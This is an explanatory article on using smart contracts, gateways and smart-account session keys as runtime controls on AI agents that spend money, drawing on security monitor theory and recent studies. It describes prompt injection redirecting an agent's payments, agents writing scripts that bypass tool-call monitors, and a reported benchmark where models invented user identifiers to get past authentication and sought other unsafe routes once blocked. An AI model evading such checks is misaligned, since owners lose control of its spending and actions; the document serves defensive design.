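# Smart contracts as runtime controls on AI agent workflows

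## What are smart contracts and AI agent workflows, and how can one govern the other?

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs the same way for everyone whenever a transaction calls it. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. The two technologies developed separately. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, described smart contracts in the 1990s, while today's agents came out of the large language models of the 2020s. They are used together when an agent handles money or other assets on a blockchain, and the literature on this is sizeable. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) gathered 317 relevant studies, systems and standards in a search that ended in December 2025. Some researchers also want to use contracts to govern agents while they work, by stopping them, holding them to limits,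 or changing what they may do partway through a task. Whether this can work depends on how blockchains and agents run.

### Blockchains, transactions and contracts

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in identical copies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a bulletin board where people can post messages but never remove them. The messages are transactions. The computers follow a common procedure to agree on the order of these transactions, so every reader sees the same record and nobody can spend the same coin twice.

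A transaction is an instruction signed with an account's private key, a long secret number. Anyone can check the signature, but producing it requires the key. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, users strictly speaking hold keys rather than coins, because the funds never leave the ledger, as the documentation page *Ethereum accounts* explains. Anyone with the key, including a thief or an AI agent, therefore has the same power over the account.

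Every validating computer must repeat every computation, so the network charges for computation in units called gas. In an example on another documentation page, *Transactions*, a plain transfer uses 21,000 units at 200 gwei each, or 0.0042 ETH in total. (ETH is Ethereum's currency, and a gwei is a billionth of an ETH.) The transaction waits in a pool until a validator puts it into a block. The block later reaches finality, after which only an attack costing many billions of dollars could undo it.

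A contract is also an account with an address and a balance, but code, rather than a key, controls it. The developers' page *Introduction to smart contracts* contains a thirty-line example modelled on Szabo's favourite comparison, the vending machine. The contract starts with 100 cupcakes. Its purchase function checks that the buyer has sent at least 1 ETH per cupcake and that enough cupcakes remain. If so, it subtracts the cupcakes from the stock and adds them to the buyer's count. A separate function for restocking the machine first checks that the call comes from the address that set up the contract.

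When a check fails, the transaction reverts: the network cancels all of its effects, although the sender still pays for the gas used. If one contract calls a second, which calls a third, an uncaught error in the third undoes the changes in all of them, according to Alchemy, a company that supplies tools to blockchain developers. Programmers call such a transaction atomic because it either happens completely or changes nothing.

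Contracts also "don't run on their own," as Parisi, Mazza and colleagues (2025) write in *Mastering Ethereum*. A contract has no private key and cannot start a transaction. It can send a message to another contract only while responding to a transaction that someone else sent. A non-technical page, also titled *Introduction to smart contracts*, gives the example of a contract that holds money for a child until a certain date. Even after that date, the money moves only when the child sends a transaction requesting it. The contract rejects requests sent before the date.

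A contract also cannot read anything outside its own chain. As Collins explains in *Oracles*, thousands of computers run the same code and must reach the same result. If a contract could look up an exchange rate on a website, different computers might get different figures, and the agreement the blockchain depends on would fail. A contract can therefore check whether an account's holder signed a transaction, or whether the account has enough funds. To check whether a parcel arrived, it needs an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to contracts, to put the answer on the chain first.

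### Agents, tool calls and workflows

An AI agent has fewer parts than a smart contract but is much harder to predict. Its model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as web search, email or a payment function. The model generates reasoning and then a tool call, which names one tool and supplies its inputs, such as the text of a search and a limit on the number of results. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result to the model as text. The model then generates the next call, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or something stops it.

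The steps together form a workflow. Companies automated workflows long before language models, but the older software calls services in a sequence that a programmer set in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's model instead chooses the tools, their order and their arguments during the run.

Suppose a bicycle maker needs 2,000 brackets and sets a purchasing agent to work. The bicycle maker is the agent's owner, the organisation on whose behalf it acts. The agent

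1. searches the web for suppliers;
2. emails three of them for quotes;
3. pays the chosen supplier a deposit of 800 dollars in stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens whose issuers aim to keep each one worth a dollar;
4. hires a second agent, run by another firm, to check the customs paperwork;
5. enters the order in the company's database.

Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, and on another day the agent might email ten suppliers and skip the customs check. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes x402, a protocol for such payments that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase has documented. A server answers an agent's request with payment instructions, the agent pays in stablecoins, and the server then delivers what the agent requested.

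Anything the agent reads can influence what it does. A supplier's web page might contain an instruction for AI systems to send deposits to a different address, a trick known as prompt injection. For that reason, *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) treats the model's choice of tool, arguments and target as something that other software has to check. Mistakes also do more harm at some steps than at others. A bad web search wastes a few seconds, but a blockchain payment, as Algithami stresses, is irreversible, and anyone who has the key can authorise one.

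### Custody contracts and approval contracts

The bicycle maker wants to limit each deposit to 1,000 dollars and allow deposits only to suppliers on an allowlist, a list of the only recipients the agent may pay. A contract can help enforce such a rule in two basic ways, as a "custody contract" or as an "approval contract". These labels are descriptive, not standard terms.

A custody contract holds the asset or right that the agent needs. The company moves 5,000 dollars in stablecoins to the contract's address and gives the agent a key that can only call the contract's payment function. That function checks the recipient against the allowlist and the amount against the limit, adds the amount to a running total, and then calls the stablecoin's contract to move the money. If the last step fails, the running total returns to its old value because the transaction is atomic.

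Suppose the injected sentence works and the agent tries to send 900 dollars to a stranger. Its software signs the transaction and the network runs the payment function, but the recipient is not on the allowlist, so the transaction reverts and the 5,000 dollars stay where they were. This would happen however thoroughly the sentence misled the model, and even if a thief had copied the agent's key, because every payment must pass the check.

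The contract can control all of the agent's spending only if the agent has no other way to pay, such as the company's card number or the key to an ordinary account with money in it. The rule also checks only the conditions written into it, so an 800-dollar deposit to a listed supplier goes through even if the supplier was a terrible choice or injected text led the agent to pick it. Gong likewise notes that a contract can enforce a spending limit or hold money in escrow, but cannot by itself determine whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent. Gong's preferred design puts hard limits as close to the wallet as possible and leaves questions of judgement to systems off the blockchain. Public blockchains also expose their contents by default, so without extra cryptography the bicycle maker's competitors could read its payment limit and the addresses of its approved suppliers.

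An approval contract only records a yes or no, which software off the blockchain must then obey. The purchasing agent's emails and database entries need this arrangement, since neither the mail server nor the database is on a blockchain. (The vending-machine contract has the same trouble if anyone wants to eat. Its cupcakes are numbers in storage, and somebody with an oven has to honour them.)

*A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines* (Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of this type built on Hyperledger Fabric, software for blockchains that only approved members can join. A supervising agent sends each proposed action to the contracts. The contracts check that the agent is on a list of permitted agents, compare the action's details with stored safety bounds, and publish an approval or a rejection. A separate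 program listens for approvals and turns each one into a request to the outside system.

The team tested this on health alerts, stock replenishment and traffic signals, using simulated services. The contracts added about 0.4 seconds to each decision and blocked 14 unsafe actions that went ahead in the version without a blockchain. That version let every action through, so the comparison is good evidence for checking actions against rules, but hardly any evidence that the rules had to be on a blockchain. The reported tests also include no case in which the listening program acted without an approval, which is the failure an approval contract is most vulnerable to.

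*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) uses two terms from security engineering. The policy decision point is a service that evaluates a tool call and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a human". The enforcement point is the software that requests the decision and acts on it. An approval contract is only a decision point, while a custody contract is both, because the same computation evaluates the rule and moves the money.

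The strength of an approval contract therefore depends on where the enforcement point is. *No Decision Without a Record* examines a system in which it is a code library wrapped around each tool. This works as long as every call passes through the library, but some agents can write and run new code, and an agent that has the mail password could use such code to send email without the library. A gateway, which is separate software that the tool calls must pass through, is harder to bypass. It keeps the password itself and sends an email only after reading an approval on the blockchain. The bicycle maker then has something close to custody again, but the gateway holds it rather than the contract, and whoever administers the gateway can override the contract.

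A smart contract can control an agent's payment without controlling the data the agent uses. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes contracts for agents that work on a task together. The code would contain the payment terms and limits on the work, such as a cap on computing resources or a ban on using certain data, and a failed verification would block the payment. In the customs check example, the contract holds the second agent's fee and can withhold it, but it does not control the bicycle maker's files. If the second agent copies a customer list that the terms put off limits, and an oracle reports the breach, the agent goes unpaid but still has the list.

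### Halting work, changing rules, updating permissions

A fixed spending limit constrains an agent without anyone having to adjust it. Governing a workflow while it runs also requires the power to halt the work, change the workflow's rules, and update its agents' permissions. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes an ambitious suite of eight contracts for organisations made up of agents. Some would turn the organisation's mandates into constraints on its workflows as they run, and a "Guardian Contract" would monitor behaviour and freeze execution at the first sign of corruption spreading between agents. Since contracts run only when called, software outside the contract would have to do the monitoring and send the transaction that triggers the freeze.

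All three powers work the same way as the cupcake contract's restocking function. A transaction changes a stored value, and later calls check the new value. To halt the purchasing agent's payments, a manager at the bicycle maker sends a transaction that sets a stored value called "paused" to true. The payment function checks that value first, and every payment reverts until someone resets it.

Changing a workflow rule might mean lowering the maximum deposit from 1,000 dollars to 500 or, if the programmer included the option, requiring two quotes on record before any deposit. Updating permissions might mean removing a supplier from the allowlist, or withdrawing the purchasing agent's right to call the payment function without changing the second agent's budget. Each of these functions needs its own check on who is calling it, because otherwise the agent could raise its own limit.

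A change applies only to transactions that run after it, so a deposit that has reached finality stays paid. Pausing payments also doesn't stop the language model. The purchasing agent can keep searching, emailing suppliers and editing the database unless the gateway in front of those tools reads the same "paused" value and blocks the calls.

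## Which of an agent's actions can a contract stop?

The "paused" switch stops the purchasing agent's deposits but not its emails because only the deposits pass through the contract. A theory from computer security, much older than blockchains or language models, explains this difference and most of what contracts can and cannot do to an agent.

### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the basic idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger was a legitimate user who writes a program to get at files meant for someone else. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach a file, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three demands:

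- nobody can tamper with it;
- it always runs;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check was off whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and nobody could test it completely.

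The bicycle maker's custody contract does well by this standard. Its payment function might be only a few dozen lines long. The agent's key can call that function but cannot rewrite it, and the stablecoin's contract will not move the 5,000 dollars unless the custody contract calls it. The line count makes the design look a little simpler than it is, since the stablecoin contract and the blockchain's own software also have to work correctly.

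Most of the difficulty in monitoring agents comes from complete mediation, the requirement that the monitor always runs. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) points out that a monitor at the level of tool calls receives only the actions the agent declares, so a script the agent writes can bypass it. Complete mediation then depends on how the system is set up, because the monitor alone cannot guarantee it.

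Recent proofs about agent monitors also depend on the monitor intercepting every effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proves properties of the verdicts returned by a gate for tool calls, but those verdicts control the agent only if every effect passes through the gate first. The designers try to ensure this by putting the gate at the single point where the agent's software invokes tools, and by running a program that looks for direct calls elsewhere in the code, though that program cannot check inside third-party components. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), whose "contracts" are formal specifications and not smart contracts, proves that a monitored run obeys its rules whatever the language model does, again assuming that the monitor intercepts the effects. Both papers' guarantees hold even if the model is hijacked, but they fail if the agent has a route to something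 like a mail server that bypasses the monitor.

### "Never" and "eventually"

A monitor cannot enforce some rules even if every relevant action reaches it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules these are for monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule, as firewalls and most operating-system protections do. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done and is about to do, but it has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

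Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, rules to the effect that some bad thing never happens. Write σ for a run of the program, meaning its sequence of steps, σ[..i] for the first i steps of that run, and τ for any continuation. A set P of permitted runs is a safety property if every forbidden run contains a point of no return:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\; \forall \tau:\;\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

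The rule "Never pay a deposit above 1,000 dollars" fits the definition. If the agent pays 1,200 dollars, nothing it does later can make the run acceptable, so the payment is the step the monitor must block. The rule "Eventually reply to every supplier who sends a quote" does not fit, because no step ever breaks it. However long a supplier has waited, the agent could still reply at its next step.

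One of Schneider's examples resembles the bicycle maker's situation. A customer pays, and the seller should then provide the service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it can't guarantee that the seller provides the service, because the seller can stop working.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), whose contracts are also logical specifications, applies Schneider's model to an agent's tool calls. When a rule requires an eventual response to some event, the paper's monitor treats the duty as pending while the session lasts and records a failure if the session ends without the response. The record helps whoever reviews the session, but it comes too late to block any of the agent's actions in that session.

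Schneider's monitor terminates the program, whereas a smart contract's revert cancels the transaction and leaves the agent running. Schneider found that notifying a program of a refusal instead of terminating it does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. However, it does let the agent try again. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests on τ-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, in which models invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked the direct one. This is why the custody contract's running total matters. If the contract checked only single payments, an agent that failed to pay 1,200 dollars at once could pay 600 dollars twice.

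Secrecy is harder to enforce than a spending limit. Whether an email reveals the company's maximum price for brackets can depend on what the agent would have written if that price had been different, and a monitor can observe only what the agent actually does. Designers therefore use a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second it rejects every message, including harmless ones.

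A deadline such as "No supplier waits more than three days for its deposit" is a safety property, since the harm cannot be undone after three days. Yet no monitor of this kind can enforce it because, as Schneider observes, nobody can stop time. A smart contract can refuse a late payment but cannot make one arrive on time. It runs only when someone calls it, so the deadline can pass without any of its code running.

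### Holding an action back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than halt a program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes edit automata, which can suppress some of a program's actions and insert others. Its example is a market where anyone who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples. If a customer pays first, the automaton holds the payment, lets the customer browse, and releases the payment and the apples together when the customer takes them. If a customer takes apples and then does something other than pay, the automaton issues a warning and doesn't let the taking go through.

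Three years later, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved that such monitors can enforce what they call infinite renewal properties, under which an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a valid state. The class includes every safety property as well as some non-safety properties, such as the rule that "a program that does anything must eventually carry out an audit".

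This is less of a way around Schneider's result than it sounds. The monitor tells the program that its actions have been accepted, but holds them all back until the audit takes place. It does not cause the audit. If the program never performs one, its actions never affect the outside world, and doing nothing complies with the rule.

Atomic transactions let smart contracts work in much the same way. If the brackets were tokens on the same blockchain, a contract could exchange them for 800 dollars in one transaction, and neither side could end up with both. But the brackets are steel and travel by lorry, so the contract would have to hold the deposit until an oracle reported that the supplier had shipped them. This would give the bicycle maker the safety property "no money without shipment", but would not guarantee that it gets the brackets.

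Both papers on edit automata describe limits that apply to agents. Ligatti and colleagues explain that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it, because nobody replies to an email they never received. Bauer and colleagues add that a monitor cannot insert an action that requires someone else's private key. If two parties agree to exchange signed documents and only one signs, the monitor cannot forge the other signature. A smart contract has no private key, so it also cannot sign an order form for the bicycle maker.

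Hempel and colleagues tested the value of holding actions back with language-model agents. Their system, Kairos, runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks what crosses the boundary, where a tool call and a home-made script both appear as file or network operations. Kairos can release, refuse or hold each one:

- It applies a held file change to a copy that only the agent can use.
- It can delay a request that needs only an acknowledgement, and give the agent a stand-in reply so that it can carry on.
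- It must decide on a request for a web page before sending it, because the agent needs the real answer.

Written rules settle most cases, and a language model or a person decides the rest.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes prompt-injection attacks, Kairos cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Kairos (85.1%) as without it (82.7%). A stricter version, which refused everything the written rules could not approve, was not measurably safer, and the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Kairos doesn't use a blockchain, but its results suggest that when an approval contract immediately accepts or rejects every proposal, rules strict enough to stop attacks may also block a lot of legitimate work.

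### The purchasing agent, step by step

Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. A smart contract cannot even observe many of an agent's actions, since they leave no trace on the blockchain. The table classifies the actions in the purchasing agent's workflow accordingly.

| Step | What a contract can do | What this depends on |
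|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about which supplier to choose | Nothing | |
| Searching the web | Record which sites the agent may visit | A gateway that blocks requests to other sites |
| Reading the pages | Nothing once the text has reached the model | |
| Emailing suppliers | Record a yes or no for each email | A gateway that holds the mail password and obeys the record |
| Paying the deposit | Revert the payment | The agent has no other money to spend |
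| Hiring the second agent | Withhold its fee | Evidence of what the second agent did |
| Entering the order in the database | Record a yes or no for each entry | A gateway that holds the database password and obeys the record |

The deposit is the only step the contract can stop outright, and it can stop only deposits that break its rules. Agents sometimes pay twice. Yin (2026) reports in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* that a working wallet agent repeated a swap of 200 dollars' worth of stablecoins after software wrongly indicated that the first had failed. The bicycle maker's contract would allow a repeated 800-dollar deposit because the supplier is on the allowlist and both payments are under the limit. To block the second deposit, the contract could require an order number with each deposit and accept each number only once. "Never pay twice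 for the same order" is a safety property, and the contract can store everything it needs to check it.

A contract can stop an email only if the gateway that sends it enforces the contract's decision. The agent proposes an email, the contract records an approval, and the gateway reads the approval and sends the message. The approval has to cover the exact recipient and text, usually through a cryptographic fingerprint of the message, and the gateway has to check that the email matches before sending it. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a request for a quote and then send the customer list. If the gateway's software is faulty or its administrator ignores the contract, an email can go out even though the blockchain records a rejection.

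Even a gateway that works correctly covers only the routes that somebody thought of. Discussing a rule against sending messages, Schneider warned that a system may contain many ways to send one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target." The purchasing agent could type its message into the contact form on a supplier's website. It could also put confidential figures into a search query, which would count as reading under most people's rules but would still send information out of the company. Running the agent inside a sealed environment like the one in Kairos closes many of these gaps, provided the environment has no other exits.

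None of the monitors discussed so far can access an agent's reasoning. This matters less than it may seem because, as Xiao and colleagues observe, reasoning has external effects only through the agent's tool calls. The custody contract can therefore stop a payment to a stranger without access to the reasoning behind it.

A database entry is easier to handle than an email because the company controls the database. The gateway can keep a proposed entry in a draft copy and discard it later, which Ligatti and colleagues call suppression. If a slow check delays the entry by an hour, the bicycle maker probably loses nothing.

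### What the Hyperledger Fabric experiment measured

Jan and colleagues used Hyperledger Fabric to build the arrangement that the table gives for emails and database entries, an approval contract with a gateway behind it. Of the three contracts they describe, one records proposed actions, another holds the safety rules, rate limits and permissions, and the third evaluates each proposal. In theory, this is about the simplest monitor possible. The printed algorithm checks the agent's identity, then compares one action with fixed bounds. It does not consult the agent's earlier actions, although the rate limits that the paper mentions would require some memory of them.

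The network had three peers, which keep the ledger, and one ordering service, which puts transactions in sequence. The agents used the small language model GPT-4o-mini. Over 50 trials, an average decision took 1.82 seconds with the blockchain and 1.42 seconds without it. Throughput fell by about 18%, from roughly 55 transactions per second to 45. The model's reasoning took the longest, at 0.9 to 1.2 seconds, while the blockchain check took 0.35 to 0.45 seconds. Response times rose by 11–18% as the number of agents working in parallel increased from 5 to 50, and proposals began to queue beyond 50.

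Since the version without contracts had no policy check, it could not have blocked any of the 14 unsafe actions. A more informative comparison would run the same algorithm in an ordinary program in front of the same tools. Because the algorithm only looks up values and compares them, that program would have blocked the same 14 actions, probably with much less delay. A blockchain might still help when several organisations share control and none trusts another to run the program, but the test did not cover that case.

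The figure of 14 also depends heavily on the model. Yin tested wallet agents on 60 adversarial cases, with and without a layer of safety checks. The checks raised the pass rate by about 74 percentage points with two models that readily carried out transactions, but by only about 3 points with a more cautious model that declined ambiguous requests. Yin concludes that testing a safety layer on a single model can produce almost any number. Jan and colleagues used a single model. A more careful one might have proposed two unsafe actions, or forty if the testers had pushed it harder.

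Actions that a contract approves one by one can still add up to harm. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, most existing systems verify single actions, and none can reliably extend this to verifying the safety of a whole task at scale. An agent that restocks a warehouse could keep every order within the contract's limits and still buy far too much over a month. To prevent this, somebody has to write a monthly limit, and the contract has to keep a running total.

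### Which rules are enforceable for assets on a blockchain?

In a survey from IC3, a cryptocurrency research initiative, Allen and colleagues explain why rules enforced while an agent is running matter more on a blockchain than elsewhere. An agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. On an ordinary platform, the operator can then suspend the agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but a decentralised system has no such operator and its transactions are final. To prevent harm, Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps, limits on the rate of transactions, and circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when its spending looks abnormal. They consider the theory of runtime enforcement, from Schneider's work to edit automata, the natural way to reason about such controls. They leave open which classes of safety properties runtime enforcement can deliver when agents control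 assets on a blockchain, and which on-chain mechanisms it would need.

Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor that can only accept an action or halt the program enforces exactly those safety properties that allow the program to do nothing and for which an algorithm can decide whether any finite run is valid. Spending caps, allowlists, single-use order numbers and a circuit breaker that trips after five payments in an hour all qualify. A breaker that trips on "suspicious" payments qualifies only once someone defines "suspicious" as a calculation on data the contract has.

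Yin proves a guarantee called execution fidelity, under which a session either leaves the ledger unchanged or executes, only once, the exact transaction that the system showed the user. The proof allows for a model that misreads requests and software that retries at the wrong moment, but it does not treat that software as an attacker. The checks run in the software around the wallet, not in a smart contract. Yin says no such layer can decide whether the transaction matches what the user meant. A request to "move my stables somewhere safer" doesn't specify a coin, an amount or a destination, so the correct response is to ask for those details.

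Many of the open questions concern agents that use several contracts at once. Schneider showed that a program watched by two monitors must obey both sets of rules. But if two custody contracts on different blockchains each cap spending at 5,000 dollars, the agent can obey both and still spend 10,000 dollars. A total limit of 5,000 dollars is a safety property of the agent's whole run, and neither contract can enforce it because neither has a record of the whole run.

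## How does a contract limit an agent's wallet, and do the limits hold?

The bicycle maker's custody contract only pays deposits to suppliers. A company whose agent also exchanges currencies, buys data or pays other agents may prefer to put the rules in the agent's wallet. It can do this with a smart account, which is a wallet that is itself a smart contract. The account holds the owner's assets, and its code checks each request before any money moves.

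Smart accounts used to be awkward for agents because a contract cannot start a transaction. As Alqithami explains in the survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, someone with an ordinary account had to send each request and pay its gas. An agent therefore needed a second account holding ETH. The ERC-4337 standard removes that need. It works with Ethereum's existing protocol, so wallet developers could adopt it without waiting for an upgrade.

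### How a smart account checks a request

With ERC-4337, the agent's software signs a "user operation" in place of a transaction. The operation names the account, the call the account should make and the most gas it may use. Ethereum's *ERC-4337* sets out what happens next:

1. The software sends the operation to a bundler, a program that collects operations from many users.
2. The bundler runs the account's check on its own computer and drops the operation if it fails.
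3. The bundler packs the remaining operations into one ordinary transaction to a shared contract, the EntryPoint.
4. The EntryPoint calls each account's validation function, which examines the signature and returns the earliest and latest times at which the operation is valid.
5. The EntryPoint calls each account whose operation passed, and the account carries out the request.

The standard lets the account's programmer decide which signatures are valid. For example, an account can accept the owner's key for any request, but the agent's key only for small payments to three suppliers. The signature covers the whole request, so a bundler can delay or ignore a payment but can't redirect it. Each request also contains a number that works only once, so a thief who copies a signed payment can't submit it again. An agent can still pay twice if it signs a second payment with a new number. If another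 contract agrees to pay the gas, neither the agent nor the account needs ETH.

Whether a rule runs in step 4 or step 5 affects whether the account pays gas for a blocked payment. If the allowlist check is part of validation, the bundler normally drops a payment to an unlisted address before it reaches the chain, and the account pays nothing. If the check runs only when the account carries out the request, the payment reverts but the account still pays for gas, so a hijacked agent could keep wasting gas by repeating the attempt.

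Daily limits are easier to get wrong, because the EntryPoint validates every operation in a bundle before it executes any of them. Suppose the agent has 100 dollars left today and signs two 100-dollar payments, and a bundler puts both in the same bundle. If the account checks the running total against the limit during validation but updates the total only during execution, both payments pass and the account spends 200 dollars. The code has to check the total and increase it in the same step.

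### A smaller key for the agent

The agent's restricted key is a session key, which the account accepts only within set rules and until a set time. The manager keeps the owner's key. Companies do not have to write the rules from scratch, because a 2023 standard, ERC-7579, defines how add-on contracts called modules connect to a smart account. Fluent's developer guide *EIP-7702* lists session keys and spending caps among these modules.

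The token allowance is an older way to delegate spending. Under ERC-20, the standard for most Ethereum tokens, a holder can approve another address to transfer up to a fixed amount. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists allowances as one way owners authorise an agent's spending. An allowance doesn't restrict who receives the tokens, doesn't refill each day, and has no expiry date under the standard.

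Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes a contract that adds a schedule. The owner signs a permission for a chosen spender, and the contract enforces it on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, and on several other networks. Coinbase lists controlling an agent's spending as one use. According to Base's documentation, the permission specifies the account, the spender, the token, the allowance per period, the period's length in seconds, and start and end times. To let an agent spend 1,000 dollars in one day, the owner would set the allowance to 1,000 dollars, the period to 86,400 seconds, and the end time to one period after the start. A supplier allowlist would need more code, because the permission doesn't specify whom the spender may pay.

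When a permission lasts longer than one period, its allowance refills at fixed times. An agent with a month-long permission and a daily limit of 1,000 dollars could spend 1,000 dollars just before a reset and another 1,000 just after it, spending 2,000 dollars in a few minutes without breaking the limit.

A company may already keep its money in an ordinary account controlled by one key. Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, which the infrastructure company Chainstack dates to 7 May 2025, lets such an account also run a contract's code. The owner signs a delegation naming the contract, and the network runs its code whenever someone calls the account. One purpose of this change, according to *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), was to let people create keys with limited permissions, such as one that can spend up to 1% of the balance per day.

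The upgrade does not itself supply those limits. Buterin and colleagues warn that the code an account delegates to gets unrestricted access to the account, and that permissions have to come from modules built on top of it. The original private key can also still sign transactions and change the delegation, according to *What is EIP-7702?* by Safe, a company that makes smart accounts. If the agent has that key, a spending limit in the delegated code does not constrain the agent.

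*Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026) proves a more general version of this point. If one key held by the owner ultimately controls a smart account's rules, the account cannot enforce an outsider's limits on how that key spends ordinary tokens. The paper describes this single-key arrangement as dominant among current ERC-4337 accounts. The result may not apply to accounts that require several signatures or contain locks imposed from outside. It doesn't rule out session keys, which limit the agent rather than the owner, but it does mean that the bicycle maker must never lend the agent the owner's key, even briefly.

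Thieves have used delegations heavily. *Who Swept My ETH?* (2026) counted about 6.7 million valid delegations between May 2025 and February 2026. In October 2025 there was a spike of 3.5 million, at least 79% of them malicious. There were far fewer victims than delegations. During the spike, 4,050 addresses whose keys had leaked accounted for about 250,000 malicious delegations, or roughly 62 each. A thief who has an account's main key does not need to defeat its spending limits, so the study is better evidence about stolen keys than about limits on agents.

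The choice of contract is a separate danger. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (2025) found that a few contracts received the vast majority of delegations. A flaw in one of them could expose many accounts at once, because each delegation gives the contract full authority over the account until the owner revokes it.

### Four requests from the purchasing agent

Suppose the bicycle maker wants its agent to buy sample parts. At 9:00 on Monday the manager sets up a session key with these rules:

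- it may pay only suppliers A, B and C;
- no payment may exceed 200 dollars;
- payments may total at most 1,000 dollars for the day;
- the key expires at 9:00 on Tuesday.

The key may call only the stablecoin's transfer function. The agent makes several payments over the next day, and the table shows four of its requests.

| Time | Request | Already spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | $180 to A | $0 | Paid |
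| Monday 11:30 | $150 to a stranger | $180 | Refused, recipient not on the allowlist |
| Monday 16:00 | $200 to B | $880 | Refused, total would reach $1,080 |
| Tuesday 9:05 | $90 to C | $880 | Refused, key has expired |

At 10:00 the validation function confirms that the session key signed the request, that the request is a stablecoin transfer, that A is on the allowlist, and that 180 dollars is within the limit of 200. It then adds 180 to the day's total, checks that the result is no more than 1,000, and returns 9:00 on Tuesday as the latest valid time. The EntryPoint checks the time and calls the account, which pays A. If the transfer failed at this last step, the total would still include the 180 dollars, so the agent would lose part of its daily allowance but could not exceed the daily limit.

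The request at 11:30 comes from an instruction hidden in a web page. The bundler drops the request before it reaches the blockchain, where the custody contract would have reverted the payment.

By 16:00 the agent has bought more samples and spent 880 dollars. A payment of 200 dollars to Supplier B would now fail. B is on the allowlist and the amount is within the limit for one payment, but it would push total spending over the limit. The agent can still pay B up to 120 dollars, or ask the manager for a new key.

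On Tuesday the payment to C would fail only the expiry check. The key expires without anyone having to send a transaction, which they would need to do to revoke it early.

A thief who copied this session key on Monday morning could make at most 1,000 dollars of unwanted payments, all to A, B and C. The thief would gain nothing unless they were one of those suppliers or worked with one. As with the custody contract, this protection holds only if the agent has no other key.

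Restricting the key to one function is as important as capping the amounts. If the key could also grant token allowances, the agent might approve a stranger to withdraw the company's stablecoins later. Granting an allowance moves no money, so a check that only adds up payments would record zero. The stranger could then empty the account without using the session key.

### Limits on a wallet provider's server

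Many companies now sell AI agent wallets with similar-sounding limits, but the limits are not always in a contract. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes a wallet whose key stays on a server in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. The agent sends its request to MetaMask's wallet service, which may simulate the transaction, scan it for threats and compare it with the owner's policy.

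In Guard Mode, that policy includes allowlists and a limit on how much money may leave in any rolling 24 hours. A request that breaks the policy waits until the owner approves it by phone or email. Beast Mode drops the allowlists and the outflow limit but still requires approval for malicious transactions and risky contracts. Both modes apply only to the server wallet. Users who supply their own recovery phrase, from which the software derives the key, do not get these limits.

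Coinbase offers both types of control. A contract enforces its spend permissions. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes a separate product that has caps per session and per transaction and keeps the keys in Coinbase's infrastructure. The company announced it on 11 February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. According to a guide by another company, Eco, Coinbase's server enforces these caps before a transaction is signed. That is second-hand evidence, but it fits Coinbase's account of where the keys are.

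Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, lets owners cap an agent's spending per transaction, day, week and month. The example in its guide uses caps of $100, $500, $2,000 and $5,000. Owners can also list permitted or forbidden addresses. They confirm each change with a code sent by email, which protects them only if the agent cannot read that mailbox. Circle does not specify in the guide whether a contract or a server enforces the caps. It is worth asking, because the two kinds of limit fail differently.

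With an ordinary blockchain account, the provider's server is a gateway, and whoever controls it can override the rules. If a fault or an intruder causes the server to sign a payment of 50,000 dollars, the payment goes through because the signature is valid and the account has no limit to check. A smart account would refuse the same payment if the server held only a session key with a lower limit.

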